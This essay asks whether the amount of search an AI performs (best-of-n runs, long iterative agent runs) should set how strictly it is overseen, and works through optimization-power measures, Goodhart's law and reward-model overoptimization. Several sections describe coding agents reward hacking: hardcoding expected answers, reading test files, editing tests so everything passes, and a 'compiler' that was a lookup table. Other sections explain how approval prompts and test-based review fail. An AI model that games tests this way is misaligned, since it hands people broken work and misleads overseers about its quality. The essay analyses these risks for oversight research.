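# Should the amount of search an AI performs decide how strictly it is overseen?

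## What the question asks

Many AI systems can improve on their first answer by searching. Search here means generating several candidate answers, actions or plans, scoring them, and using the scores to choose one or to guide further candidates, not looking things up on the web. Companies and regulators already have reasons to watch some AI systems more closely than others, such as the computation used to train them or their results on tests of dangerous skills. A newer question is whether the amount of search a system performs should be another reason.

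Suppose a company has a coding agent, which is a language model that can write files, run commands and read the results. The company gives the agent a specification for a small database and a few dozen automated tests, and tells it to make the tests pass. In the first run, the agent works through the job once and stops. In the second, the company starts the agent 1,000 times from the same files and keeps the finished program that passes the most tests. In the third, the agent works for days, repeatedly changing its program and rerunning the tests. The model, permissions and instructions are the same in every run, and nobody approves individual steps, so the runs differ only in the amount of search. Should the second and third runs face stricter oversight than the first?

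Both are realistic uses of such a system. The second is an example of best-of-n, which means producing n candidates independently and keeping the one with the highest score. The third resembles the set-up in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies whether agents take forbidden shortcuts. There the agent repeatedly edits a solution file, scores it with a program it cannot alter and logs the attempt, until its time runs out. Long unattended runs also happen in commercial work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes a user whose coding agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for the morning.

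### Search, proxies and reward hacking

Search effort is the amount of searching a system does, which can be measured in candidates, steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), computing time or agents. Search breadth is how different the candidates are from one another and how much of the space of options they cover. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a thousand attempts by the same model at the same task take a lot of effort but may produce only near-copies. The days-long run may produce fewer complete programs, but each builds on the last, so it can reach a result that no single attempt would have reached. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) formally describes the candidates a system can reach as depending on where it starts, its budget, and the machinery that generates, repairs, discards and stores candidates.

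*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent's work as a tree, which helps to distinguish the runs. The root is the starter code, each node is a whole program, and each branch is an attempt to improve on the program above it. The 1,000 independent runs are 1,000 branches straight from the root. The days-long run is one long chain, with side branches if the agent sometimes returns to an earlier version.

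Some effective systems do not search. *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try many options, where only the final choice matters, from processes that get one path through the world, where every decision matters. A guided missile is the second kind, because it cannot fly its route many times and keep the best flight. The coding agent has features of both. It selects one program from 1,000 runs, but every run executes commands with real permissions. If run 412 deletes a shared folder, discarding that run's program does not restore the folder. Oversight of a search may therefore have to cover the rejected candidates as well as the one selected.

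The tests in the example are a proxy, a measurable score that a system has to raise as a stand-in for what people want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday cases in which user ratings stand in for helpful conversation and passing tests stand in for working code. The company wants a working database but has told the agent to make the tests pass, and a program can pass them without working properly.

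Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. *EvilGenie* (2025) lists ways a coding agent can do this: write the expected answers into the program, have the program read them from the file of test cases, or edit the test files so that everything passes. Zhao and colleagues found that one agent's 2,900-line "compiler", which was supposed to translate source code into machine instructions, was a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Milder cases are harder to spot. In one of their tasks, also a database, the visible tests check each kind of query separately, while tests hidden from the agent combine them. An agent that builds each feature in isolation can therefore pass every visible test and still deliver a database that fails on a realistic query.

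None of this requires the model to have meant harm or broken a written rule. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise judges cheating on AI evaluations by whether a solution goes against the evaluator's intent. This matters in the 1,000-run case because each attempt could be a good-faith effort, and a line of code that sorts by score could pick out the flawed program.

More search is a concern because it gives an unlikely shortcut more chances to turn up, and the selection rule favors that shortcut if it scores well. But a sound solution also gets more chances, and the winner of the 1,000 runs may simply be the better database. Which effect is larger depends on the proxy, the task and the kind of search, and only evidence can settle it.

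### What oversight consists of, and what it costs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate work by people who monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. They judge it by whether harms become rarer or less severe. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would use "oversight" mainly for detection and correction, and "control" for cases where people or technical limits prevent a failure beforehand or as it happens. The question of how strictly to oversee an AI covers both.

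Oversight of the coding agent can take five forms. A person can approve an action before the agent takes it. A person or a program can monitor the agent while it works and stop it. Someone can review the finished code afterwards. The company can isolate the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment without access to live systems or the open internet. The company can also report to outsiders, for example by telling a regulator about a planned run or a serious incident. More of any of these makes oversight stricter, but they differ greatly in the resources they require and in how well they work on an agent that searches.

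Approval is the most familiar form of oversight and scales worst. If each of the 1,000 runs needed permission 50 times, somebody would face 50,000 prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, who face far fewer prompts, approved 97% of them. In a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact rates may not carry over to other workplaces, because the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic, which sells the product, published the numbers to explain a change in its default settings. Still, the decline over a session is a bad sign for any rule that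 requires more prompts when an AI searches more. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns, more generally, that frequent or hurried requests for approval reduce the benefit of delegating and can make the review itself worse.

Constant prompts can also reduce output. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced them with the automatic check submitted about 25% more code changes for merging, though customers who chose to switch may already have differed from the rest.

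Monitoring and later review have a different weakness. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched their agents at work and relied mostly on checking the result. Two complained that they had to reread the code after every round of fixes because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. This is manageable for the second run, which leaves one winning program to read. The third run may produce hundreds of successive versions, and the developers in the study, who mostly delegated small tasks, had not faced anything like that.

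More relevant here, many of the developers in the same interviews took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. That is reasonable when the tests are an independent check. In the second and third runs, however, the search chose the program for passing those tests, so a perfect score is weaker evidence that the program is correct. A reviewer would need to run other tests or read the code.

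Isolation works without anyone watching, and it covers the 999 rejected attempts as well as the one the company keeps. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability must be configured separately, and an agent that cannot reach the company's systems cannot do much of the work people want from it. Reporting does not hinder the agent while it runs, but it comes too late to stop the harm it describes, except where a company must give notice beforehand. Manheim and Homewood also point out that firms have reasons to hide failures or not to look very hard for them.

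### What could decide how strict to be

Search has four main rivals as a yardstick.

- Goal-directedness is how well a system's behaviour fits the supposition that it pursues a goal; Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose to regulate a close relative, agency, which they break down into rigid preferences, independent operation and persistence in the face of obstacles.
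- An autonomy level is a grade for how far a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps.
- A capability score is a measured result on tests of what a system can do, and the safety frameworks of several leading AI companies, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes, already use thresholds for dangerous capabilities to trigger stricter measures.
- Training compute is the total computation used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above a set amount.

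Some of these measures would not distinguish the three runs in the example. Training compute is identical in all three, and the autonomy level is the same on most scales because nobody approves steps in any of them. A capability score might separate the runs, but only if the testers allowed the agent as many attempts as the company does. A measure of goal-directedness might single out the third run, where the agent keeps returning to the same target after failures.

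Training compute doesn't capture differences in how much an AI searches, and this matters in practice. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the main compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on inference compute, the computation used when a trained model runs. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that best-of-n sampling and longer reasoning can change how risky a model is without further training.

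Missing a difference is a fault in a measure only if the difference matters, so it helps to decide first what a good measure has to do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute by listing the features that make a measure useful to a regulator. Slightly adapted, that list gives four tests.

**The measured quantity must track risk**, so that more of it usually means more danger. Heim and Koessler admit that training compute tracks risk only through a series of loose links, from more compute to lower prediction error, then to greater capability, and then to greater risk. For search, more candidates would have to lead to a higher score, a higher score to a result nobody wanted, and that result to actual harm. The last link depends heavily on what the AI has permission to do, so a thousand attempts in a sealed sandbox could well be safer than one attempt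 on a bank's live records.

**People must be able to measure the amount of search before harm occurs.** Developers can estimate training compute before training begins. The company in the example knows that it is about to start 1,000 runs, but it knows much less about the third run. In *BAITBENCH*, the instructions encourage the cycle of editing and scoring but nothing enforces it, so the agent decides how many candidates to try, and the total is known only at the end. People must also choose whether to count candidates or estimate optimization power, which expresses in bits how unlikely such a good result would be without optimization.

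**It must resist manipulation.** Heim and Koessler argue for training compute because a developer who cuts it to avoid the rule also cuts the model's abilities. They add that outside parties such as cloud providers can verify the figure. A limit on candidates per account looks weaker on both counts. Ansari lists users who spread their requests over many false identities among the threats that any oversight of inference must address, and such a user could split 1,000 attempts across 20 accounts without reducing the total search.

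**It must leave harmless systems alone.** Heim and Koessler want to spare small firms and low-risk models the burden of compliance. This concern is broader for search, because a lot of harmless software uses it. A chess program examines an enormous number of moves before playing one, and nobody needs to approve them. Manheim and Homewood similarly say that further supervision of a text-adventure game arguably serves no purpose, but they warn that developers can easily call their own products harmless.

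Heim and Koessler observe that the quantities easiest to measure tend to track risk least closely. They argue that a crude measure may trigger a light requirement, such as a notification or a closer look, but that burdensome and binding requirements should wait for a more precise one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further and rules out using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The same distinction applies to search. A company could treat the number of attempts as a signal that someone should look at the second and third runs, or it could let that number determine which safeguards they get. Choosing safeguards this way requires a much better measure.

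## How optimization power is measured

Optimization power is meant to measure improvement by how improbable a result at least as good would be without optimization. A company can count the attempts its coding agent makes, but that count doesn't measure how much those attempts improved the database.

The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed the definition that most later discussions start from. The calculation in *Optimization* has three steps:

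1. Rank every possible outcome from worst to best, according to some set of preferences.
2. Find the share of all outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. The answer is in bits.

The optimization power of an outcome *x* is −log₂ P(*x* or better), where P is the probability without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gives the example of a system that reaches the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight are at least as good, so the probability is 1/4 and the power is 2 bits. Reaching the best of the eight would take 3 bits. A result that only one random try in a million would match has a power of log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. Each extra bit halves the probability, so 30 bits corresponds to about one in a billion.

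A result can score highly without being the best possible. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Faster and safer cars are possible, but almost no other arrangement of the same atoms would be a car.

### The ranking and the baseline

The same program can score very differently under two rankings. Suppose the agent's database passes every visible test by looking up memorised answers, and only one attempt in 1,000 passes that many. It scores about 10 bits when attempts are ranked by tests passed, but close to zero when they are ranked by usefulness to the company, because it cannot answer a real query and nearly every other attempt is at least as good. A high score therefore shows only that few attempts do as well on the chosen ranking, which in AI search is normally the proxy.

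Often nobody has written down the ranking. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has odds of about one in a billion, so someone could suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. The economist Robin Hanson commented on Yudkowsky's post that, with enough freedom to choose the preferences, any behaviour looks like optimization. Yudkowsky replied that a supposed preference is worth assuming only if it helps to predict what will happen. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he adds that the gain in prediction must be large enough to justify assuming a mind with unknown preferences. Hanson's objection matters little for the searches in the database example, because the tests supply the ranking. It matters more when an overseer suspects that an agent is pursuing something other than its score.

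The baseline is harder to settle. Suppose a program must find the smallest prime above one million. Its correct answer counts as about 30 bits of optimization if the possible answers run up to a billion, but about 40 if they run up to a trillion. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel assume a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. A commenter on their post argued that finding this distribution is most of the problem. A taco, for example, is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and anyone who could write down the right default probabilities would already know which outcomes were easy.

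For a language model, at least, the base distribution is a natural choice. It describes how likely the model is to give each possible output when it answers once, without selection. The company could run its agent several hundred times, score every program and see how rare the winning score is.

Bits above the base distribution measure what selection added, not what the system can do, which makes them awkward to use for oversight. Suppose a weak model writes a program of a certain quality once in 1,000 attempts, while a strong model does so half the time. When each delivers such a program, the weak model gets about 10 bits and the strong model gets 1, although the programs are equally good and any danger they pose is the same.

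Rare results also take many attempts to measure. If none of 1,000 single attempts matches the program from the days-long run, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which means at least 8.4 bits, but the real figure could be 9 bits or 900. Yudkowsky accepts in *Measuring Optimization Power* that nobody can calculate exact figures for most real problems, but he defends the idea as a standard for judging rougher methods.

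### Resources and difficulty

The definition doesn't account for how much time or computing the system used. Tim Tyler, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, pointed out that exhaustive search, which tries every option, therefore usually gets the highest score.

The same complaint came up four years later in the comments on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012). One reply was that resources already count indirectly, because the measure applies to outcomes a system reaches. A machine that has one year and spends it on an exhaustive search it can't finish produces nothing and scores zero. The critic answered that ten minutes and ten years of the same search would then get different scores. That is a problem for rating an algorithm in the abstract, but much less of one for an overseer, who deals with a particular model on particular hardware and would probably want the ten-year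 run to score higher.

Yudkowsky left resources out of optimization power and suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by resources used. This ratio works badly because optimization power is measured in bits, which are logarithmic. Blind guessing needs about 1,000 tries to get 10 bits and about a million to get 20. Bits per try fall from 0.01 to 0.00002, so the same procedure looks 500 times less intelligent because it ran for longer. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was "handwaving" and that he might have to settle for comparing systems with the same resources.

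*Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) measures problem-solving in living things by comparing effort instead of outcomes. It defines search efficiency as the base-10 logarithm of a ratio: the effort a random walk would take, divided by the effort the organism takes. An organism that needs 100 steps where a random walk would need a million scores 4. Efficient searchers are a problem for any rule based on effort, because they reach the same result with less of it. If the strictness of oversight depended on effort alone, it would loosen as searchers became more efficient.

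Rarity is also a poor guide to difficulty. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Toby compared two tasks that each require ten million bits of output. The first requires every bit to be the same. Only two outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power, although a few lines of code can do it. The second requires the output to play as a pleasant song, which is much harder but counts as fewer bits because far more outputs qualify. Yudkowsky replied that the identical bits really would be harder to find for a system that guessed at random and saw the tester as a black box. He said people think the task is easy because they see the short program immediately. Another commenter objected that the identical bits would again be easier to find if the tester gave graded marks instead of "good" or "bad".

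Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made the general point in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. A tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find without such a slope.

In a guessing game, finding a number between one and a million by blind guessing takes hundreds of thousands of tries on average. If the player hears "higher" or "lower" after each guess, 20 guesses are enough. Both results count as about 20 bits of optimization. The coding agent's days-long run somewhat resembles the guided game, because each round of test results shows where the program still fails. An overseer who reads "one in a million" as "needs a million attempts" could badly underestimate what a short, guided search can reach.

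Bits also don't measure how good or bad a result is. Armstrong observes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. A commenter on the same post gives an example in which outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit then secures nearly all the value, and another 100 bits add almost nothing. A small difference in bits can also separate a harmless result from a harmful one. For example, a program that deletes customer records might be only two bits rarer than one that does not.

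*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) criticizes the discussion of optimization power for making no use of computational complexity, the theory of how much computing a problem requires. A critic of the measure replied there that optimization power was still a good informal concept as long as nobody took it too literally, which seems about right.

### Other ways to define optimization

A ranking cannot show whether second place was almost as good as first or barely better than last. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore tried replacing it with utilities, which are numbers that show how much better one outcome is than another. They take the average utility expected by default, with the worst outcome counted as zero, and calculate what share of it comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. They then convert that share to bits as before.

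They were not satisfied, because the score depends on the worst outcome even when that outcome cannot happen. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 5 and 10, reaching the best one scores 0.58 bits, since it supplies 10 of the 15 units of value. Adding a catastrophe worth minus one million, with a probability of zero, raises that score to 1.58 bits, although nothing about the system has changed.

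*Towards Measures of Optimisation* also examines a proposal by John Wentworth, which assigns each outcome a probability that grows with its utility. The measure is the number of bits needed to encode the actual outcome using those probabilities. Better outcomes take fewer bits, so raising expected utility is the same as lowering the expected number of bits. But each bit saved is then one unit of utility gained, and utility has no natural unit. Doubling every utility leaves the preferences unchanged but doubles the difference in bits between two actions.

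*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer by how the probabilities of outcomes change as its optimization power, a number *k*, increases. At *k* = 0, every outcome keeps its original probability. As *k* rises, the expected score never falls, and for large enough *k*, almost all the probability is on outcomes that score close to the maximum. In one of the paper's examples, the optimizer multiplies each outcome's original probability by *e* to the power of *k* times its score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With four equally likely outcomes that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best has a 25% chance at *k* = 0, about 64% at *k* = 1 and more than 99.9% at *k* = 10.

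A setting like this is useful in proofs, but it can't be used to compare systems. Cross and colleagues also allow an optimizer that jumps straight to the best outcome as soon as *k* is above zero, so *k* = 1 can mean weak or complete optimization. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar parameter for "optimization pressure", and lowering it keeps a system's behaviour closer to a baseline distribution. A developer who builds in such a parameter knows its value before the system runs. The coding agent in the database example has a budget but no such parameter.

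Under a definition from the theory of dynamical systems that doesn't use bits, something is an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions into a small set of target conditions, and still does so after a disturbance. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate will still arrive at the right answer if someone overwrites the estimate halfway through. By contrast, if someone moves one of several billiard balls rolling around a table, the balls will probably come to rest somewhere else.

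By this definition, a system optimizes more strongly if it can recover from more kinds of disturbance, and from larger ones. If part of the database were damaged during the days-long run, the agent would probably notice the failing tests and repair it, whereas nothing would repair the winner of the 1,000 runs if it were damaged after the search had ended. Measuring optimization in bits would not capture this difference.

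The definition also has problems. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies as an optimizer, but a formula that gives the best answer in one step arguably does not, because there is no path to disturb. *Defining optimization*, a page from the research group Dovetail, accepts that systems like the ball are optimizers, though boring ones. It gives the cap on a water bottle as another hard case, since the cap greatly reduces the number of places the water can go, but hardly anyone would call it an optimizer. The page also acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

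### Selection and control

Part of the confusion comes from using the word "optimization" for two activities. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* calls them selection (trying many candidates and keeping the best) and control (getting only one path, as a guided missile does). *Control vs Selection* illustrates selection with a device that teleports its user to any point in space and back, so the user can look for a target by visiting places.

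Demski argues that optimization power is fairly objective for selection but much more subjective for control. In selection, the options and the scoring rule are explicit, so anyone can compare the chosen option with a random one. In control, a missile, for example, flies only one path, so the alternatives are flights that never happened, and observers can reasonably disagree about which ones to include. They may also have to infer the system's goal.

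Many systems do both selection and control. A chess program examines a large number of moves internally, which is selection, and then plays one, which is control. *Selection vs Control* points out that such a system can succeed in two ways, by finding an option that scores well in its model of the world and by doing well in the world itself. If the model is wrong, the system can find a very high-scoring option and still fail in the world. A search can also involve control. When each candidate takes a long time to test, choosing which one to test next is a control decision because the system cannot get that time back.

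How easily a system can evaluate candidates therefore matters a great deal. A system that can easily try every option can keep the best, while one that can try only once has to get that attempt right. A company can move its coding agent towards selection by running every attempt in a fresh sandbox and deleting the sandbox afterwards. On live systems, rejected attempts can still do damage, and the number of bits gained by the winning program doesn't include what the other 999 programs did.

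### Power, effort and breadth

Optimization power describes the result a mind achieves rather than the effort it spends searching. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* made this distinction after admitting to years of "thinking sloppily" about it. An observer can judge optimization power without knowing how the mind works, but search effort depends on the particular searcher. The commenter suggested measuring effort as something like the number of rounds multiplied by the resources each round uses.

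Optimization power can be high when the amount of search is low, and vice versa. A program that looks up perfect checkers moves in a stored table would have high power compared with random play, but it does no search during the game. In an earlier discussion under the same post, a commenter felt that climbing a single hill takes less power than finding the highest of many peaks, even when both results are equally rare. Yudkowsky responded with the example of a checkers program that plays provably correct moves. He wrote that the commenter's argument seemed to imply that playing checkers requires no optimization power, since a machine can do it as mechanically as water runs downhill. Another commenter objected that a known solution may still have taken optimization to produce. It matters for oversight both that the program with the stored table does no search during the game and that somebody's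 search may have produced the table.

Effort can also be wasted. If a bug in the company's scoring program gives all 1,000 databases the same score, the company will choose one more or less at random, and the expected result will be no better than from a single attempt.

Search breadth helps explain why the same effort can achieve different amounts. If 1,000 attempts are small variations on five designs, the company has in effect chosen among five, which is closer to 2 bits of selection than to 10. But breadth doesn't guarantee a good result, because a thousand very different programs may all be useless.

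These quantities also become visible at different times.

| Quantity | 1,000 independent runs | One run lasting days |
|---|---|---|
| Search effort | Number of runs known before the start | Only a ceiling, if the company sets a time or token limit |
| Search breadth | Can be estimated from a small trial | Becomes visible as the program changes |
| Optimization power | Can be estimated afterwards from the scores of single attempts | Often only a minimum, even afterwards |

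Of the three, an overseer can reliably know only effort in advance, and only if somebody fixes the number of runs or sets a limit that the agent cannot change. For independent runs, the number of runs also roughly predicts power, since the best of 1,000 attempts will typically be about a one-in-1,000 result. This prediction fails when each attempt builds on feedback from the last. In the guessing game, 20 blind guesses would typically reach between 4 and 5 bits, while 20 guided guesses reach 20 bits. If the days-long run had a limit, the overseer would know the most effort it could take, but not how unusual its final program might be.

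## Why more search against an imperfect target finds unintended results

Suppose that one in 10,000 of the coding agent's programs is an exploit, meaning a program that outscores all honest work on the tests without being a usable database. A single run then gives the company an exploit with probability *p* = 1/10,000. With best-of-n the company keeps the highest scorer, so it gets an exploit whenever at least one of the *n* runs produces one. The chance that all *n* independent runs avoid exploits is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of ending up with one is

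1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If an agent has a 0.01% chance of cheating on each run, independently of the other runs, the chance that it cheats at least once is about 9.5% over 1,000 runs and about 63% over 10,000. More runs raise this risk even though the agent's tendency to cheat stays the same.

The calculation assumes that exploits outscore honest work, but they may only tie with it. Suppose one program in 100 is a sound database that passes every test, and an exploit can at best do the same. If the company breaks ties at random, the winner will be an exploit at most about 1% of the time, however many runs it adds, because sound programs outnumber exploits 100 to 1 among the perfect scorers. The risk is greater when scores have no upper limit. If the company ranked the programs by speed, for example, a table of memorised answers could beat every real database.

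### How far selection can shift the odds

Whatever the scoring rule, best-of-*n* can raise the probability of any kind of bad output at most *n*-fold. The selected output can be bad only if at least one candidate is bad, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the chance for a single candidate. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) express the change as a formula in which best-of-*n* multiplies an output's probability by *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, where *u* is the output's rank in the base distribution, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. This factor reaches its maximum, *n*, only for outputs with the highest proxy score.

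The ceiling applies only to the program the company keeps. If the runs take place on live systems, the expected damage from all 1,000 is about 1,000 times that from one, even if the company then selects perfectly.

Researchers more often describe selection by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base distribution, which measures how far the probabilities have moved. It takes the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old one, and averages over the new distribution. For best-of-n without tied scores, the result is

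ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The logarithm of the factor above is ln *n* + (*n* − 1) ln *u*. The formula is the average of this logarithm for the winner, whose ln *u* averages −1/*n*.

| Runs | Chance of an exploit | Ceiling | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 nats |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% | 3.6 nats |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 10% | 5.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% | 8.2 nats |

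As the number of runs rises from 1,000 to 10,000, the KL divergence grows by about 40% while the chance of an exploit grows more than sixfold. An overseer who watched only the divergence could easily miss this, because it averages over all outputs and rare ones barely affect it. A system that behaved like the base model, except that it produced exploits 1% of the time instead of 0.01%, would have a divergence of only 0.04 nats, about a fifth of the divergence produced by picking the better of two runs.

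The ceiling is more informative about a particular danger, but to calculate it the overseer needs to know *p*, the chance that a single run produces an exploit. A test of 1,000 single runs without an exploit would show only that *p* is probably below about 0.3%. For best-of-1,000, that gives a ceiling of 300%, which is useless. To show that best-of-1,000 returns an exploit at most 1% of the time, the company would need about 300,000 single runs without an exploit.

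### Goodhart's law

These examples illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the score is true quality plus a random error, the highest scorer probably has both good quality and a lucky error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate probably isn't the best one. Selecting by score still works better than choosing at random, but the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. When quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a program that scores four points above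 average is, on average, two points above average in quality. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among the agent's typical programs, those that pass more tests are probably better databases, but the few with the highest scores may be lookup tables. This happens either because the designers learned the relationship from too little data or because the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what they were built for. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because ordinary cases give little warning of a sharp change.

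*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone changes the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything, or a coding agent edits the test files so that its code passes.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. The standard example is the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras for the reward.

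Selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal kinds. The other two require someone or something to act on the measure. Any of the 1,000 runs might do this, and selection would then favor the runs that did.

### When quality peaks and then falls

More attempts usually improve the result at first, so the practical question is when they start to make it worse. The exploit example can be extended to show this. Suppose that the quality of honest programs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the tests rank them correctly, and that exploits score higher still but are worth nothing. The average quality of the winner is then

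[*n*/(*n* + 1)] × (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1/10,000, this comes to 0.50 for one run, 0.98 for 100, 0.90 for 1,000 and 0.37 for 10,000, so the company would do better with one run than with 10,000. The value peaks at about 100 runs, when the chance of an exploit is still only 1%. By then the best honest program is nearly perfect, so further runs can improve it very little, while the chance of an exploit keeps rising.

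Khalaf and colleagues studied when such a decline is inevitable. As *n* grows, the selected attempts increasingly come from the top of the proxy ranking. If true quality rises with the score at first but falls near the top, enough attempts must lower the average quality of those selected. If quality rises throughout the ranking, more attempts keep helping, and if it falls throughout, even a second attempt hurts. In the remaining case, which they call "reward grokking", quality falls and then rises along the ranking, so selection can lower average quality before raising it.

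They also state that the curve turns at most once for any bounded measure of quality. That seems too broad, because if quality rose and fell twice along the ranking, average quality could do the same as *n* grew.

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Since human judgments are expensive, a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels, then used the proxies to choose among a language model's answers and checked the winners against the gold model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

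*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, and *α* and *β* are constants fitted for each proxy. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They think regressional Goodhart largely explains why *α* is lower for the gold score than for the proxy score, and that extremal Goodhart mostly accounts for *β*, which shrank as the proxy models got larger.

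This decline is much gentler than the one in the exploit example. If a curve of this form peaks at 100 attempts, about three-quarters of the gain is left at 10,000, and the company would need about five million attempts to lose it all. How steeply quality falls depends on how bad the top scorers are, which can't be inferred from the number of attempts. Gao and colleagues measured average scores, so their curve is of little use for predicting rare disasters. They warned that their results might not carry over to models able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, which the models in their experiments were too weak to do.

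A better proxy moves the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the permitted KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, the limit comes from the data, and moving further from the base distribution only risks overoptimization. Since *K* for best-of-n is close to ln *n*, the useful number of attempts grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on *M* with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, and the formula fitted well, even when they added so much noise that about a third of the labels changed. But the returns are small. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only about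 40%.

The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it can't show where the peak is. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for locating it, but the method requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs. For the database, engineers or a much more thorough set of tests would have to assess a few hundred programs.

### When more search keeps helping

Overoptimization isn't inevitable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy score as true quality plus an error. They find that what happens to quality as the score required for selection rises without limit depends on how common very large errors are.

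A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise its tail is light, as in a normal distribution. If the errors are independent of quality and have light enough tails, and quality has no upper limit, then expected quality keeps rising as selection gets stricter. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, expected quality eventually drops back to the average of the base distribution, the same as with no search.

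For example, suppose that quality follows a standard normal distribution and that an error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³. An error above 20 then occurs in one output in 8,000, while quality above 20 occurs in fewer than one in 10⁸⁸. Almost every output that scores above 20 will therefore have ordinary quality and a huge error.

Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, partly by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. This seems to conflict with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues' theorem about light tails assumes that errors are independent of quality, and they think the results seem to conflict because this assumption probably fails in practice.

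Dependence between error and quality can make selection fail even without a heavy tail. In the exploit example, quality collapses because the programs with the largest errors are worthless, and no score needs to be extreme. Kwa and colleagues describe a milder case, in which only outputs of middling quality have errors. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large errors, and stricter selection stops improving quality.

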